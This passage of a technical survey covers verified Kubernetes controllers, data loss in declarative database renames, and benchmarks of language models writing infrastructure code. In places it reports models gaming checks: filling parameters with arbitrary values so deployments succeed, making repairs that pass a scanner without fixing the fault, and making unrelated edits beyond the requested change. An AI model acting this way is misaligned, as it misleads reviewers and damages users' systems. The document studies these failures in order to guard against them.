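Each controller took about two and a half person-months to write and verify, and a laptop checks each proof in less than three minutes. After verifying a basic FluentBit controller, the researchers added 28 features. On average, each feature took less than a day and changed 47 lines, 19 of them in the proof. The ZooKeeper controller takes about twice as long per run as the established one, but the other two controllers are faster than their established counterparts, and runs account for less than 1 percent of the time a change takes.

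The proofs exposed four serious bugs in the researchers' early versions, and some of these bugs also existed in the established controllers. One left their ZooKeeper controller stuck after a crash during scaling. Earlier tests of the established ZooKeeper controller had injected many faults but missed a similar bug, because it appears only under a particular workload and timing.

Sun and colleagues estimated how many bugs the property rules out by looking at those that two testing tools had found in 16 popular controllers. In 70 of these bugs (69 percent), the controller never reached the described state, which can't happen in a controller with the property. But this percentage covers only bugs that testing tools can find, and a survey of failures reported by users, discussed at the end of this section, gives less favourable results.

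### One proof for every description

Anvil provides the reusable proof that the case for descriptions relies on, though each proof covers only one controller. If an agent used shell scripts to make a hundred changes to ZooKeeper clusters, each script would need its own proof. That proof would also have to cover a crash after every line, and there is usually no other program to resume a crashed script. With the verified controller, the agent writes a hundred values of the description d, and the existing theorem covers all of them, including combinations of settings that nobody considered when writing the proof. The agent can still ask for the wrong state, but as long as the theorem's assumptions hold, it can't write a description that leaves the controller stuck before reaching the described state.

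The ZooKeeper controller accepts only descriptions of ZooKeeper clusters, and Kubernetes has thousands of controllers. Each would need its own proof, revised after every change to its code. A proof is worth the effort when many changes go through the same controller, but not for a one-off data migration, where it would not be reused.

Language models could also weaken the argument by making proofs easier to produce. *Transforming the Hybrid Cloud for Emerging AI Workloads* (2024), a research roadmap, proposes looking for ways to generate code together with a proof that it is correct. If an agent could do that for each script, verifying an engine once would save less work. But someone would still have to state what each script should achieve, and that statement would effectively be a desired-state description.

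### What the theorem leaves open

For the ZooKeeper controller, match(d) compares the description with objects in the data store. It checks, for example, that the stateful set specifies three servers. Whether three servers run depends on Kubernetes' own controllers and on the machines, which the theorem doesn't cover. The web service with three replicas depends on them too.

In 2024, Sun and colleagues were working on verified versions of the built-in ReplicaSet, Deployment and StatefulSet controllers. In *Verification and Testing of Cloud Infrastructure Systems*, Sun (2025) presents the work so far as a first step and recommends that existing controllers continue to be tested until verified ones can replace them. Qi and colleagues made the chain of controllers faster by having the controllers exchange messages directly. They used the specification language TLA+ to check that their design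 still converges.

The theorem also barely limits how a controller reaches the declared state. A controller could delete all three ZooKeeper servers and their disks, create new ones, and still satisfy the property. Developers have to rule out such harm with additional theorems, which depend on the application. RabbitMQ can lose data when a cluster shrinks, so Sun and colleagues also proved that their RabbitMQ controller never reduces the number of servers.

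They had first tried to prevent this with a rule that rejects any edit to a description that lowers the number. While working on the proof, they found a way around the rule. A user can delete a description that asks for five servers and create a new one that asks for three. Kubernetes doesn't always remove the old stateful set immediately, and if it is still there, the controller reduces it from five servers to three. The rule doesn't prevent this because nobody edited a description. The controller now waits until the old stateful set is gone.

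The property partly protects the frame, meaning everything a change should leave alone. It holds for all of a controller's descriptions at once, so the controller can't satisfy one by permanently breaking another. This requirement exposed the naming bug. The property doesn't protect objects outside the controller's descriptions, such as another application's database.

The proof also depends on the model of the environment. People have to check about 2,300 lines of the three controllers by reading them, plus about 7,800 lines of Anvil itself. After finishing the proofs, Sun and colleagues ran 854 tests with crashes, which found no bugs, and 993 tests with varied descriptions, one of which found a bug in the ZooKeeper controller. The controller got stuck because a badly configured ZooKeeper can keep running while rejecting all changes, and the model didn't include that case. The theorem also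 doesn't cover interference from controllers that the model leaves out, and most clusters will have such controllers.

A proof about a controller cannot show that the declared state was the right one to request. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) lists a failure in which users applied an updated manifest that omitted the number of replicas. Kubernetes used the default of one, as a verified controller would have, and the service ended up with too few pods.

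### Bugs in controllers without proofs

An agent that writes Kubernetes manifests today will mostly depend on unverified controllers. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of ten popular controllers with a tool called Sieve. Sieve disturbs a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate, then compares how the cluster's state changes with and without the disturbance. It found 46 serious bugs, of which the controllers' developers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22. Only 3.5 percent of its reports were false alarms.

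Controllers that work correctly on their own can also fail together. In one case from *Kivi*, a five-machine cluster ran a service with ten pods. The scheduler was set to spread the pods evenly if possible, but also to prefer certain machines. A second controller, the descheduler, treated the even spread as mandatory and removed pods that violated it. The Deployment controller replaced them, the scheduler put the new pods back on the preferred machines, and the cycle repeated. This is another case of run C, but here each controller did what its settings required.

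Kivi looks for such conflicts with a *model checker*, a program that tries every possible order of events in a simplified model. It covers six controllers. Large clusters have too many possible orders to check, so Kivi starts with a tiny cluster and gradually enlarges it. Three machines and six pods were enough to show every known failure that Liu and colleagues reproduced, though they acknowledge that this gives no absolute guarantee for larger clusters. The method suits agents' work because it checks the settings of a particular cluster, where an agent is likely to introduce a conflict.

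*Garen* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examines 51 bugs in which Kubernetes controllers acted on inconsistent information. Many remain unresolved, and Kubernetes developers often rejected proposed fixes because they would have broken existing software or slowed it down. Garen makes each run of a controller atomic, so either all of its changes take effect or none do. This would prevent the halfway state in the ZooKeeper example without requiring the programmer to foresee it. Garen resolved 18 of the open bugs and added less than 3 percent to response times.

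The Kubernetes project is working on part of the same problem. According to Kubernetes (2026), version 1.36 includes features that help when a controller works from outdated information. Such a controller can take a wrong action, act too late or not act at all, and developers usually notice only after it has done something wrong in production.

*Who Watches the Watchers?* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 412 reported failures of 13 *operators*, which are controllers that manage a particular application, such as a database. In 215 cases the fault lay in how the operator interacted with something else, and in 91 of those (42 percent) it was the application itself. Gu and colleagues argue that existing tools, including Anvil, Sieve and Kivi, don't address faults between an operator and its application. Anvil's ZooKeeper controller is a partial exception because its developers wrote a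 model of ZooKeeper by hand, but the one bug that remained after the proof was in that model.

When the main copy of a PostgreSQL database failed, the operator replaced it with a copy that had not yet received the latest changes, and those changes were lost. The end state still matches a description that asks only for a working database with a certain number of copies. Of the 215 interaction failures, half caused a complete outage of the application and 3.3 percent caused silent data loss. A program that checks an agent's change should therefore compare the Kubernetes objects with the manifest and also query the application, for instance to confirm that the newest records are still there.

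## Renaming a database column, a change the end state does not settle

An engine can lose data even when neither the engine nor the application has a fault. Suppose a company keeps a table of 10,000 customers, each with a number in a column named `phone`. The developers want to rename this column to `telephone` and ask an agent to do it. The agent edits the description, which here is the table's definition in SQL, the language of most databases:

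```
old description                  new description

CREATE TABLE customers (         CREATE TABLE customers (
  id     integer PRIMARY KEY,      id         integer PRIMARY KEY,
  name   text,                     name       text,
  phone  text                      telephone  text
);                               );
```

An engine that compares the two definitions finds one column too many and one too few. It can remove the difference in two ways:

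```
drop and add                     rename

ALTER TABLE customers            ALTER TABLE customers
  DROP COLUMN phone;               RENAME COLUMN phone
ALTER TABLE customers              TO telephone;
  ADD COLUMN telephone text;
```

Both produce the table that the description asks for, but only the rename keeps the numbers:

```
                        start       drop and add    rename

column name             phone       telephone       telephone
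customer 1              555-0101    (empty)         555-0101
numbers in the table    10,000      0               10,000
matches description     no          yes             yes
```

Whether the engine renames the column or drops it and adds a new one, the next run finds nothing to change. A proof that the engine always reaches the declared state, like those for the Kubernetes controllers, would hold either way. If the engine dropped the column, restoring the old description would bring it back without its data.

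### Why a stricter description doesn't help

The agent could add a requirement that every customer has a telephone number, but an engine could meet it by writing "unknown" in all 10,000 rows. The agent could also copy all the numbers into the description, but that would work only until a customer changed their number.

No fixed set D of acceptable end states can solve this. Take two possible starting states, s and t, that differ only in the number of customer 1:

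```
       phone before    telephone after a correct rename

s      555-0101        555-0101
t      555-0199        555-0199
```

To work for both starting states, D has to contain both correct end states. But then it also accepts 555-0199 for a customer who started with 555-0101.

The request is really a *relation*, a set of pairs of states, one before the change and one after. A pair (s, s′) is acceptable if

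s′(i, telephone) = s(i, phone) for every customer i.

The frame condition, s′(v) = s(v), is also a relation, but it doesn't protect the phone numbers here. The `phone` column is supposed to disappear, so it isn't part of the frame.

To check the relation, a program needs information about the old state after that state is gone. It could compute a fingerprint of all pairs of customer and number before the change and again afterwards, then compare the two fingerprints. A customer who updates their number in between would cause a false alarm, so the company would have to block edits briefly.

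An engine also can't keep checking a relation every hour for years, as it can an end state. The rename command fails on the second run because the `phone` column no longer exists. Anyone who wants a repeatable rename has to tell the engine the old name and give it a way to check whether the rename has already happened.

### Telling the engine the old name

An engine could guess that a missing column and a new one of the same type are the same column. PlanetScale's *Handling table and column renames* explains why this database service doesn't act on such guesses. If the old table had `phone` and `fax` side by side and the new one has only `telephone`, either column could have been renamed. PlanetScale warns the user in simple cases but doesn't generate a rename. Alembic's *Auto Generating Migrations* says that this Python tool also treats a rename as adding one column and deleting another,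 and that someone must always review and correct its proposed changes. By default, Alembic also proposes dropping any table that the description omits.

Atlas, another tool for database changes, used to ask a person at the terminal whether a column had a new name. According to Atlas' *Declarative Schema Renames*, an agent running without a terminal had no way to answer, so the tool dropped the old column and created a new one. The author can now put the answer in the description:

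```
-- atlas:renamed_from phone
telephone text
```

With this line, Atlas generates the `RENAME COLUMN` command, and a reviewer can see next to the new name that a rename was intended. The hint links the two states, but it can express only a simple correspondence. Suppose the old table had separate columns for landline and mobile numbers, and the company wanted to merge them into `telephone`. Redgate's *SQL Source Control 5* recommends creating the new column, copying the data with a script, and only then dropping the old columns. Someone still has to decide which number to keep when a customer has both. Prisma's *Editing a migration* describes a similar decision. When a developer adds a required column, someone has to decide what value to give existing rows, because the new definition doesn't supply one.

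Terraform has the same problem when an author renames an entry in the description. If a server's entry changes from `a` to `b`, a `moved` block keeps Terraform from replacing the server:

```
moved {
  from = aws_instance.a
  to   = aws_instance.b
}
```

As HashiCorp's *Refactor modules* explains, Terraform looks for `a` in the state file before it computes the plan. If it finds an entry, it treats the server as `b` from then on. If an installation never had an `a`, Terraform ignores the `moved` block and creates `b` as usual. The block is therefore safe to apply repeatedly, and the same file works for old and new installations. Renaming the server is easier than renaming a column because only Terraform's name for it changes.

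The drawback is that the description has to include some of its own history. If the author later renames `b` to `c`, HashiCorp recommends adding a second block and keeping the first, so that both moves can be applied to installations still at `a`. If an old block is deleted, the plan for such an installation can include destroying its server. An agent tidying up a configuration might well remove these blocks, because they have no effect on installations that are already up to date.

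### A list of steps with a record

Many developers write the steps themselves, in numbered files called *migrations*. In the web framework Ruby on Rails, the rename looks like this:

```
class RenamePhone < ActiveRecord::Migration[8.1]
  def change
    change_table :customers do |t|
      t.rename :phone, :telephone
    end
  end
end
```

The migration file's name begins with a timestamp, which determines the order in which migrations run. Ruby on Rails' *Active Record Migrations* describes how Rails adds this timestamp to a table called `schema_migrations` after the migration succeeds, so the next run skips the file. This record makes the migration idempotent, even though the rename alone isn't. sqlite-utils' *Database migrations* and Liquibase's *What is the DATABASECHANGELOG table?* describe the same kind of record in two other tools. ISconf used marker files in much the same way to record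 completed steps.

Rails migrations also have the weaknesses of ISconf. If an agent corrects a migration that has already run, Rails skips the corrected file. If someone renames the column back by hand, Rails does nothing, because it records only that the migration once succeeded. Old migrations can fail on a new machine if they depend on application code that has since changed.

For this reason, Ruby on Rails recommends creating new databases from a schema file, which Rails generates from the current structure of the database. A new database has no phone numbers to lose, so both ways of getting a `telephone` column give the same result and describing the end state is enough, whereas an existing database needs the steps.

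### Two of three servers

Three web servers use the customer table. Their program asks for `phone`, so the company has to install a version that asks for `telephone`, and it wants at least two servers available throughout. This is a condition on the whole path of the change:

available(sᵢ) ≥ 2 for every i from 0 to n.

A comparison of the first and last states can't check this, because all three servers are running in both. The limit has to tell the engine how to proceed, and a Kubernetes Deployment has settings for that. Kubernetes' *Deployments* says that the controller moves towards the desired state "at a controlled rate". The author can set this rate with `maxUnavailable`, the number of pods that may be unavailable during an update, and `maxSurge`, the number of extra pods that Kubernetes may start:

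```
                 default settings        maxUnavailable: 1

maxSurge: 0

start            3 old                   3 old
first pod        3 old, 1 starting       2 old, 1 starting
then             2 old, 1 new            2 old, 1 new
...
end              3 new                   3 new

fewest
available        3                       2
```

Both settings default to 25 percent. According to Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*, the system rounds the first down and the second up, so with three pods it allows no unavailable pods and one extra pod.

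These settings limit only updates. An administrator can set a *disruption budget* for other planned interruptions, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, it doesn't restrict updates. The company therefore has to state its limit in two places, and an unplanned failure, such as a broken machine, can still violate it. If the limit is a percentage, it also depends on the number of pods in the description, so when an agent changes `replicas` from 3 to 1, the permitted minimum falls too.

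Even a perfect update causes trouble here, because the old and new versions of the program run side by side for a while. If the column is still named `phone`, the new version fails, and if it is already named `telephone`, the old one does. PlanetScale avoids the conflict by replacing the rename with six steps:

1. Add an empty column `telephone`.
2. Install a version of the program that writes new numbers to both columns.
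3. Copy the existing numbers to `telephone`.
4. If needed, make the new column mandatory.
5. Install a version that uses only `telephone`.
6. Drop `phone`.

The rename takes at least two descriptions, one with both columns and one with only the new column. The steps between them matter as much as the descriptions, because an agent that skips step 3 loses nearly all the numbers in step 6.

The detour makes checking easier, though. Between steps 3 and 5, the old and new values are in the same row, so the relation between two states becomes a condition on one:

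telephone = phone for every customer.

A single database query can test this. It has to run before step 5, because after that new numbers go only into `telephone` and the columns may legitimately differ. Atlas' *Safe DDL on Large Warehouse Tables* likewise recommends checking the live table when a change's safety depends on the data, because comparing definitions doesn't examine the rows.

A rule about steps gives further protection. Atlas' *Destructive Change Policy* describes a setting that omits every `DROP` command from generated migrations. If an agent forgot the rename hint, the table would have an empty `telephone` column and an intact `phone` column, which is annoying but easy to repair. A second check rejects any `DROP` that a developer or agent writes into a migration by hand. The company can configure this check so that a comment in the file can't switch it off.

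### A notice, a key and a fault

After the rename, the company wants to ask every customer once to confirm their number. Sending a notice is an event that doesn't change the table, so a description can cover it only if the company records it, for example in a new column `notice_sent_at`. The desired state is then a date in this column for every customer. If the sending program crashes after 6,000 customers, the next run continues with the other 4,000.

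The record doesn't quite guarantee that each customer gets exactly one notice. If the program crashes after sending a notice but before saving the date, that customer gets a second one. If the program saves the date first and then crashes, the customer may get none. A migration can avoid this problem in databases that can save the changed structure and the record in one transaction, but sending an email can't be part of a transaction.

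Terraform now supports events through *actions*. HashiCorp's *Terraform actions* lists sending notifications, clearing a cache and restarting virtual machines as uses. Engineers previously had to do such work outside Terraform. In TechTarget's *HashiCorp Terraform actions adds Day 2 ops Ansible ties*, Erik Grina Raassum of the consultancy Sopra Steria calls the lack of support for ongoing operations Terraform's "biggest shortcoming".

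An author can run an action from the command line or attach it to the creation or update of a resource. HashiCorp's *Invoke an action* points out that an attached action can run even if nobody has edited the configuration. For example, if Terraform reverses a colleague's manual change to a server, that counts as an update and the action runs again. This does little harm if the action clears a cache, but if it sends a notice to 10,000 customers, they would get a second message. Actions don't change the state of managed resources, so the company would still need its own record of sending the notice.

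The servers also use a secret key to log in to the database, and the company wants to replace it. "Replace the key" describes a relation between the old state and the new one, since the new key must differ from the old, and each further run would replace it again. The company could instead specify that the key was created after 1 October. This is a condition on one state, so an engine can check it repeatedly if the date is stored.

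Investigating a fault is harder to specify as a desired state. Suppose twelve customers have no number after the change and the agent has to find out why. It may read logs for an hour without changing anything. The company could ask for a report that names a cause, and a program could check that the report exists, but not whether that cause is correct.

### The case for explicit steps

Some engineers generally prefer to specify steps rather than an end state. 37signals' *Leaning imperative* explains why the software company left Kubernetes and manages its servers with Chef and its own tool, Kamal. The post argues that explicit commands take more space but are easier to understand and repair, especially for someone woken by an alert at three in the morning. When a command fails, the error message identifies it. The post contrasts this with an outage at Reddit, where a setting still used an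 outdated name for a type of machine after a Kubernetes upgrade. The engineers had to find the mistake while the system kept trying to change itself.

37signals has the better argument about the column. `RENAME COLUMN phone TO telephone` is shorter than the new table definition and specifies what should happen to the existing numbers. The post's own example, a Chef task that creates a virtual machine with a shell command, is less convincing because the published lines contain no condition that skips the command if the machine already exists. 37signals also has predictable workloads and plenty of spare capacity, so it has little use for automatic scaling. It gives no measurements for its claim that the applications have become more reliable, and it concedes that many tools mix both styles.

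In Google's podcast, Dominic Hutton replies from experience with long scripts that new colleagues can learn a system from its description, but not from 400 lines of shell code. Niccolo' Cascarano adds that an engine with a model of the whole system can enforce rules between its parts, for instance that the program's version must never be ahead of the database's. Such a rule would stop the new web servers from starting before the `telephone` column exists. However, building the model takes a lot of work. Cascarano estimates that a team starting out has modelled half of its system if it is lucky, and that a tenth exists only in people's heads. Hutton also thinks every team should agree on the order in which database migrations, programs and infrastructure change. He has seen many incidents in which people had assumed different orders, and descriptions that don't specify an order wouldn't have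 prevented them.

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, address software whose core logic consists of language-model agents. They argue that its specification "must describe permitted behavior rather than only desired state". Their specification S therefore defines a set of permitted traces:

E_S = {τ : Permitted_S(τ) = 1}

A trace τ records the agents' actions, the decisions of human reviewers, and the changing set of agents and tools. The specification can limit which tools each agent may use and how much a run may cost, and it can require approval for certain actions, such as every `DROP COLUMN` on the customer table.

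Luo and Leon-Garcia acknowledge that a permitted trace can fail to achieve its goal, and leave the criteria for success to each application. Traces, as they define them, don't include the contents of a database either, so the company would still need a separate check that compares the phone numbers. They ran their prototype 50 times on each of three example applications, with a script that approved every request. The runs show that the prototype can pause an agent for approval, but a reviewer who approved every request, as the script did, would have let the 10,000 phone numbers be lost.

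## How well language models write desired-state descriptions

Renaming a column is hard to express in a desired-state description, but many other changes, such as adding a server or encrypting a disk, are easy to express, provided that the agent's language model writes the description correctly. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) compared descriptions with other ways of working by building four agents to manage virtual machines in Azure. One wrote Python programs, one wrote shell commands, one wrote Terraform descriptions, and one clicked through Azure's web console. The first three ran on Azure Copilot, a version of GPT-4 adapted to Azure, and the fourth ran on GPT-4o.

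### The same tasks through four interfaces

The agents had eleven tasks:

- *Provisioning:* create one machine, create three machines in one network, and connect three machines to a load balancer.
- *Updates:* attach another disk, switch on boot diagnostics, and turn a standard machine into a *spot* machine, a cheaper kind that Azure can take back when it needs the capacity.
- *Monitoring:* answer five questions about existing machines, such as whether a machine is running or what disks it has.

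Yang and colleagues ran each provisioning task eight times with differently worded requests. An attempt failed if it took more than 100 actions, such as writing a program or clicking a button.

```
                  provisioning     updates         monitoring
                  rate   steps     rate   steps    rate   steps

Python            0.67    4.5      0.67    2.0     0.80   1.25
shell commands    1.00    1.6      0.67    3.0     0.80   1.0
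Terraform         1.00    2.0      0.33    5.0     0.40   2.5
web console       0.33   46.0      0.67   20.0     1.00   2.75
```

Language models did equally well with shell commands and Terraform when creating machines, but they succeeded twice as often with shell commands on update and monitoring tasks. All the success rates are thirds or fifths, so they probably measure the share of tasks solved rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. If so, the difference is only one update task and two monitoring tasks.

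The Terraform agent did best at the hardest update. Azure can't turn an existing machine into a spot machine, so someone has to delete and recreate it. The Terraform agent changed one attribute, and Terraform worked out the deletion and recreation. The other three agents had to save an image of the machine, delete the machine, and create a new one from the image, and they failed at saving the image. The rates fit a pattern in which the Terraform agent solved only the rebuild and the other agents solved everything else.

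This comparison may make Terraform look better than it should. An image preserves the files on the machine's disk, but Terraform doesn't copy data when it replaces an object. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the new spot machine still had the old one's files. If those files were lost, an operator might prefer an agent that failed before deleting anything.

For the two simpler updates, Yang and colleagues blame the *context window*, the amount of text a model can process at once. The state file should help an agent with updates, but it was too long to pass to the model in full. They expect a longer window would help, though they didn't test this. Models in 2026 have much longer windows, so this weakness may have disappeared.

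The monitoring results matter less for the proposal that agents should write desired-state descriptions. Listing a machine's disks took one step with Python or shell commands and eight with Terraform, which isn't designed for such lookups. But lookups change nothing, so an agent can do them with shell commands and make its changes through Terraform. Yang and colleagues also recommend combining interfaces, as long as the agent doesn't use another interface to change resources that Terraform manages, which would leave the state file out of date.

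This result is early, since it comes from only eleven tasks and models from the GPT-4 generation, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares shell commands with lists of predefined operations on one software task, but doesn't include desired-state descriptions. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, but didn't compare interfaces.

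### Four levels of success

Most other studies measure how often a model writes a correct description. Their scores range from below 10 percent to 100 percent, largely because they mean different things by "correct". It helps to separate four levels:

1. *It parses.* The text follows the grammar of the language.
2. *The provider accepts it.* The resource types and attributes exist, and the engine can compute a plan.
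3. *It deploys.* The cloud creates everything in the description.
4. *It does what the person asked for.*

Suppose the request is for a database with encrypted storage. An agent can fail at each level:

```
what the agent writes                   first level it fails

a block without a closing bracket       parses

encrypt_storage = true                  provider accepts it
(no such attribute)

a machine size that the region          deploys
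doesn't offer

storage_encrypted = false               does what the person

asked for
```

A description that passes the first two levels defines a set D of end states. Passing the third level shows that the engine can reach a state in D. Only the fourth level depends on W, the set of states the person wanted.

### Valid Terraform and the right Terraform

The usual starting point is IaC-Eval, a set of Terraform tasks from 2024. GPT-4 solved 19.36 percent of them, compared with 86.6 percent of a set of Python tasks. Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, updated 186 of the tasks and tested newer models. Each description had to pass Terraform's validation command, produce a plan, and satisfy rules that express what the task asked for. Jouini didn't deploy the results, so the test covers the second level and, through the rules, part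 of the fourth. On the first attempt, the models did as follows:

```
                              GPT-4o        GPT-5.4

fails validation              76            28
produces no plan              15            14
breaks the task's rules       18            28
passes everything             77 (41.4%)    116 (62.4%)
```

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's improvement over GPT-4o comes from writing more descriptions that pass validation. Among descriptions with a working plan, about 19 percent broke the task's rules for both models (18 of 95 for GPT-4o and 28 of 144 for GPT-5.4). This doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 misunderstands requests as often as GPT-4o, because the additional tasks for which it produced a working plan may have been harder.

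GPT-4o scored 70.4 percent when it could consult the documentation. Letting it also see its errors and retry up to three times raised the score to 84.4 percent, but 14 descriptions still broke the rules. When Jouini included the rules in the prompt, that number fell to three and the overall score rose to 93 percent. Jouini concludes that most of the 14 failures came from missing information rather than a lack of ability. This is plausible, since people often leave requirements out of requests, but a model that can see what the test checks can also write a description just to pass it.

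Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, divided the work among several agents that plan, write and check, and used feedback from trial deployments. This raised GPT-5's score on IaC-Eval from 54.90 to 74.02. Without the feedback, the score was only 56.93, so dividing the work helped little on its own.

These tasks start from nothing, whereas an agent at work usually edits an existing project. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such edits. The projects average ten files and use Amazon's Cloud Development Kit, which lets programmers generate a description from ordinary code. An edit succeeded if the generated description passed all of the task's tests, which did not involve deploying it.

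The best of 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34 percent of the tasks at the first attempt. With detailed error messages and a second attempt, it solved 64 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 65 percent when it could also consult documentation. Tarasova and colleagues warn that the two higher scores may be too optimistic, because the error messages sometimes contained the exact values needed to pass the tests. The newest models they tested date from spring 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

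### Deployed and still wrong

In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions for 153 tasks by deploying them with CloudFormation, Amazon's own engine for such descriptions. They chose it over Terraform because it can delete in one operation everything a description created, which makes it easier to start each test with an empty account.

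Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, deployed between 20.8 and 30.2 percent of the tasks at the first attempt. They then received error messages and tried again:

```
attempts allowed     average of six models     best model

1                    24.6%                     30.2%
5                    51.6%                     66.7%
10                   70.7%                     91.6%
15                   74.8%                     95.5%
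```

With help from a cloud engineer and up to 25 attempts, every model got above 90 percent. This is weaker evidence of how well agents work alone, because the engineer consulted the reference solutions and gave hints as specific as "Add CidrBlock: 10.0.0.0/16 to the VPC resource".

Zhang and colleagues then checked the final descriptions for 51 randomly chosen tasks against an engineer's list of required resources and attributes. On average, 58.8 percent contained all the required resources, 40.5 percent contained all the required attributes, and only 25.2 percent contained both. The test may have been too strict, since one engineer wrote the list and a vague request can have several good solutions. Still, the 25 percent success rate at meeting the request is far below the rate of over 90 percent at deployment.

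The gap exists because the cloud checks only whether it can create the resources. A storage folder that anyone on the internet can read deploys as easily as a private one. Error messages don't help here, because a wrong description that deploys produces none.

Error messages can lead a model to write a wrong description. The most common error in Zhang and colleagues' tests was a parameter without a value. The model had left a gap for something like a network or a login key, apparently assuming that the user already had one. When the deployment failed, some models filled the gap with an arbitrary value. A made-up name usually causes another error in an empty account, because nothing there has that name, but in a company's account a name such as `default` may well be in use. The deployment can then succeed with the wrong login key on the new server.

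An empty account also has nothing that a bad change could damage, so the experiment can't measure how often a model's description would harm existing resources, which is the third of the four questions about any change.

### What the person didn't ask for

Security is a large part of what people want but rarely mention. For *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 89 requests for Ansible and Puppet code. 7 percent of the results were secure. When the researchers asked for secure code, the secure share rose to 17 percent for GPT-4o and 8 percent for Gemini.

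These figures don't apply to ordinary requests, because Firouzi and colleagues derived the 89 requests from insecure code and designed them to invite flaws. For example, a request might ask for passwords to be protected with SHA1, an outdated method, and a model that uses it has done what the person asked. It is more worrying that 75 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 56 percent of Gemini's contained a flaw and no warning about it.

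*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested newer models on more ordinary requests. Each model wrote 510 Terraform descriptions for storage, encryption keys and networks. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of valid descriptions, at 85.3 percent, compared with 80.4 percent for Claude Opus 4. The researchers then ran two security scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on the valid descriptions.

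When the request didn't mention security, none of the descriptions by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the security scanner Checkov. When the request listed the rules of Checkov and a second scanner, Trivy, along with the attributes they require, 23.1 percent of Claude's descriptions passed Checkov and 92.5 percent passed Trivy. GPT-5.4 was the best at writing valid Terraform, but only 1.4 percent of its descriptions passed Checkov and about 17 percent passed Trivy.

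The difference between Claude's two scores shows how much a "secure" rating depends on the scanner. A description passes Checkov only if it breaks none of the applicable rules, so one missing access log counts as much as a database open to the internet. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that unless researchers run the same scanner on descriptions written by people, they can't tell whether the models are careless or the scanner flags nearly everything. Firouzi's and Vargas's studies have no such baseline, so they don't show that an agent writes less secure descriptions than an administrator would.

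### A valid repair of the wrong setting

A scanner's finding can also be the start of a task, in which the agent has to repair a flawed description. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, tested this with 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes manifests. Each repair has to pass three gates, V1 to V3, and a fourth measurement is only for information:

- *V1:* the repaired file parses.
- *V2:* Checkov no longer reports the violation that the agent had to repair.
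- *V3:* Checkov reports no violation of a rule that the original file obeyed.
- *V4:* the number of changed lines.

One of the Terraform files describes the machines that Amazon should start when a service needs more capacity. Checkov reports that their disks aren't encrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responds by switching off the machines' public internet addresses:

```
                               original    first      correct

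repair     repair

associate_public_ip_address    true        false      true
disk encryption                not set     not set    true

V1: file parses                yes         yes        yes
V2: encryption rule met        no          no         yes
```

The first repair is valid Terraform, and a hurried reviewer might accept it because machines without public addresses are harder to attack. V2 catches it because the disks are still unencrypted. The program then returns Checkov's output to the model, which adds the encryption on its second attempt.

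Chauhan compared three procedures. In the first, the model got one attempt and a general instruction to fix the security problem. In the second, it also got one attempt, but the prompt named the rule and the affected resource. The third began like the second and allowed two retries with feedback. These are the shares of Terraform repairs that passed V1, V2 and V3:

```
                     general        rule       rule named,
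                     instruction    named      two retries

Claude Opus 4.6      46%            34%        92%
Claude Sonnet 4.6    44%            32%        68%
Llama 4 Maverick     50%            42%        70%
```

V1 rejected none of the repaired Terraform files because they all parsed, but it uses Checkov's parser and doesn't check whether the attributes exist. Passing V1 is the first level of success, and passing Jouini's validation test, which GPT-5.4 failed in 28 of 186 cases, is the second.

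The single-attempt results probably make the models look worse than they are. With the general instruction, a model may repair a different flaw from the one V2 checks. Naming the rule unexpectedly lowered the scores. Chauhan suggests that the models then repaired only the named resource, although other resources in the file broke the same rule. V2 checks the whole file, so it rejects such a repair even if the named resource is now correct. The Kubernetes manifests were simpler, usually with one application per file, and both Claude models repaired all 20 with every procedure.

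The 92 percent figure has a different weakness, because Checkov both provides the feedback and checks the result. A repair can pass a scanner's checks without fixing the problem. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 removed 84.7 percent of Checkov's alarms, but 20.4 percent of the apparent successes were invalid or didn't address the fault.

The gates also protect little of the frame. Suppose the model had encrypted the disks and also switched off the public addresses. This repair would pass V1 and V2, and V3 too unless the second change broke another rule. V4 would count one more changed line, but it has no limit. If customers connect to the machines directly, they would lose access as new machines replaced the old ones. A Terraform plan would list both changes, and a program could reject the second, but someone would have to state before the agent edits the file that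 it may change only the encryption attributes.

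## Agents that name a change and leave the edit to a program

If an agent can't edit a configuration file directly, it can't slip in an unrelated edit, such as switching off public addresses while encrypting a disk. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) applies this idea to Kubernetes manifests, which people usually write in YAML, a text format that uses indentation to show what belongs together. The agent names one resource, one field and a new value. An ordinary program of about 150 lines then finds the right place in the file and makes the edit, which a person reviews before it takes effect.

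### From a field and a value to one changed line

Suppose a file describes a mail program and a web service with three replicas each (other details left out):

```
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: mail
spec:
  replicas: 3
---
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: web
spec:
  replicas: 3  # never below 2
```

An agent investigating slow responses decides that the web service needs five. It outputs only this:

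```
kind:        Deployment
name:        web
field_path:  spec.replicas
new_value:   5
reason:      requests are queueing
```

Davineni calls this a *field-change intent*. The program turns it into an edit in four steps:

1. It looks up "Deployment web" in an index of all the manifests and finds the second half of the file.
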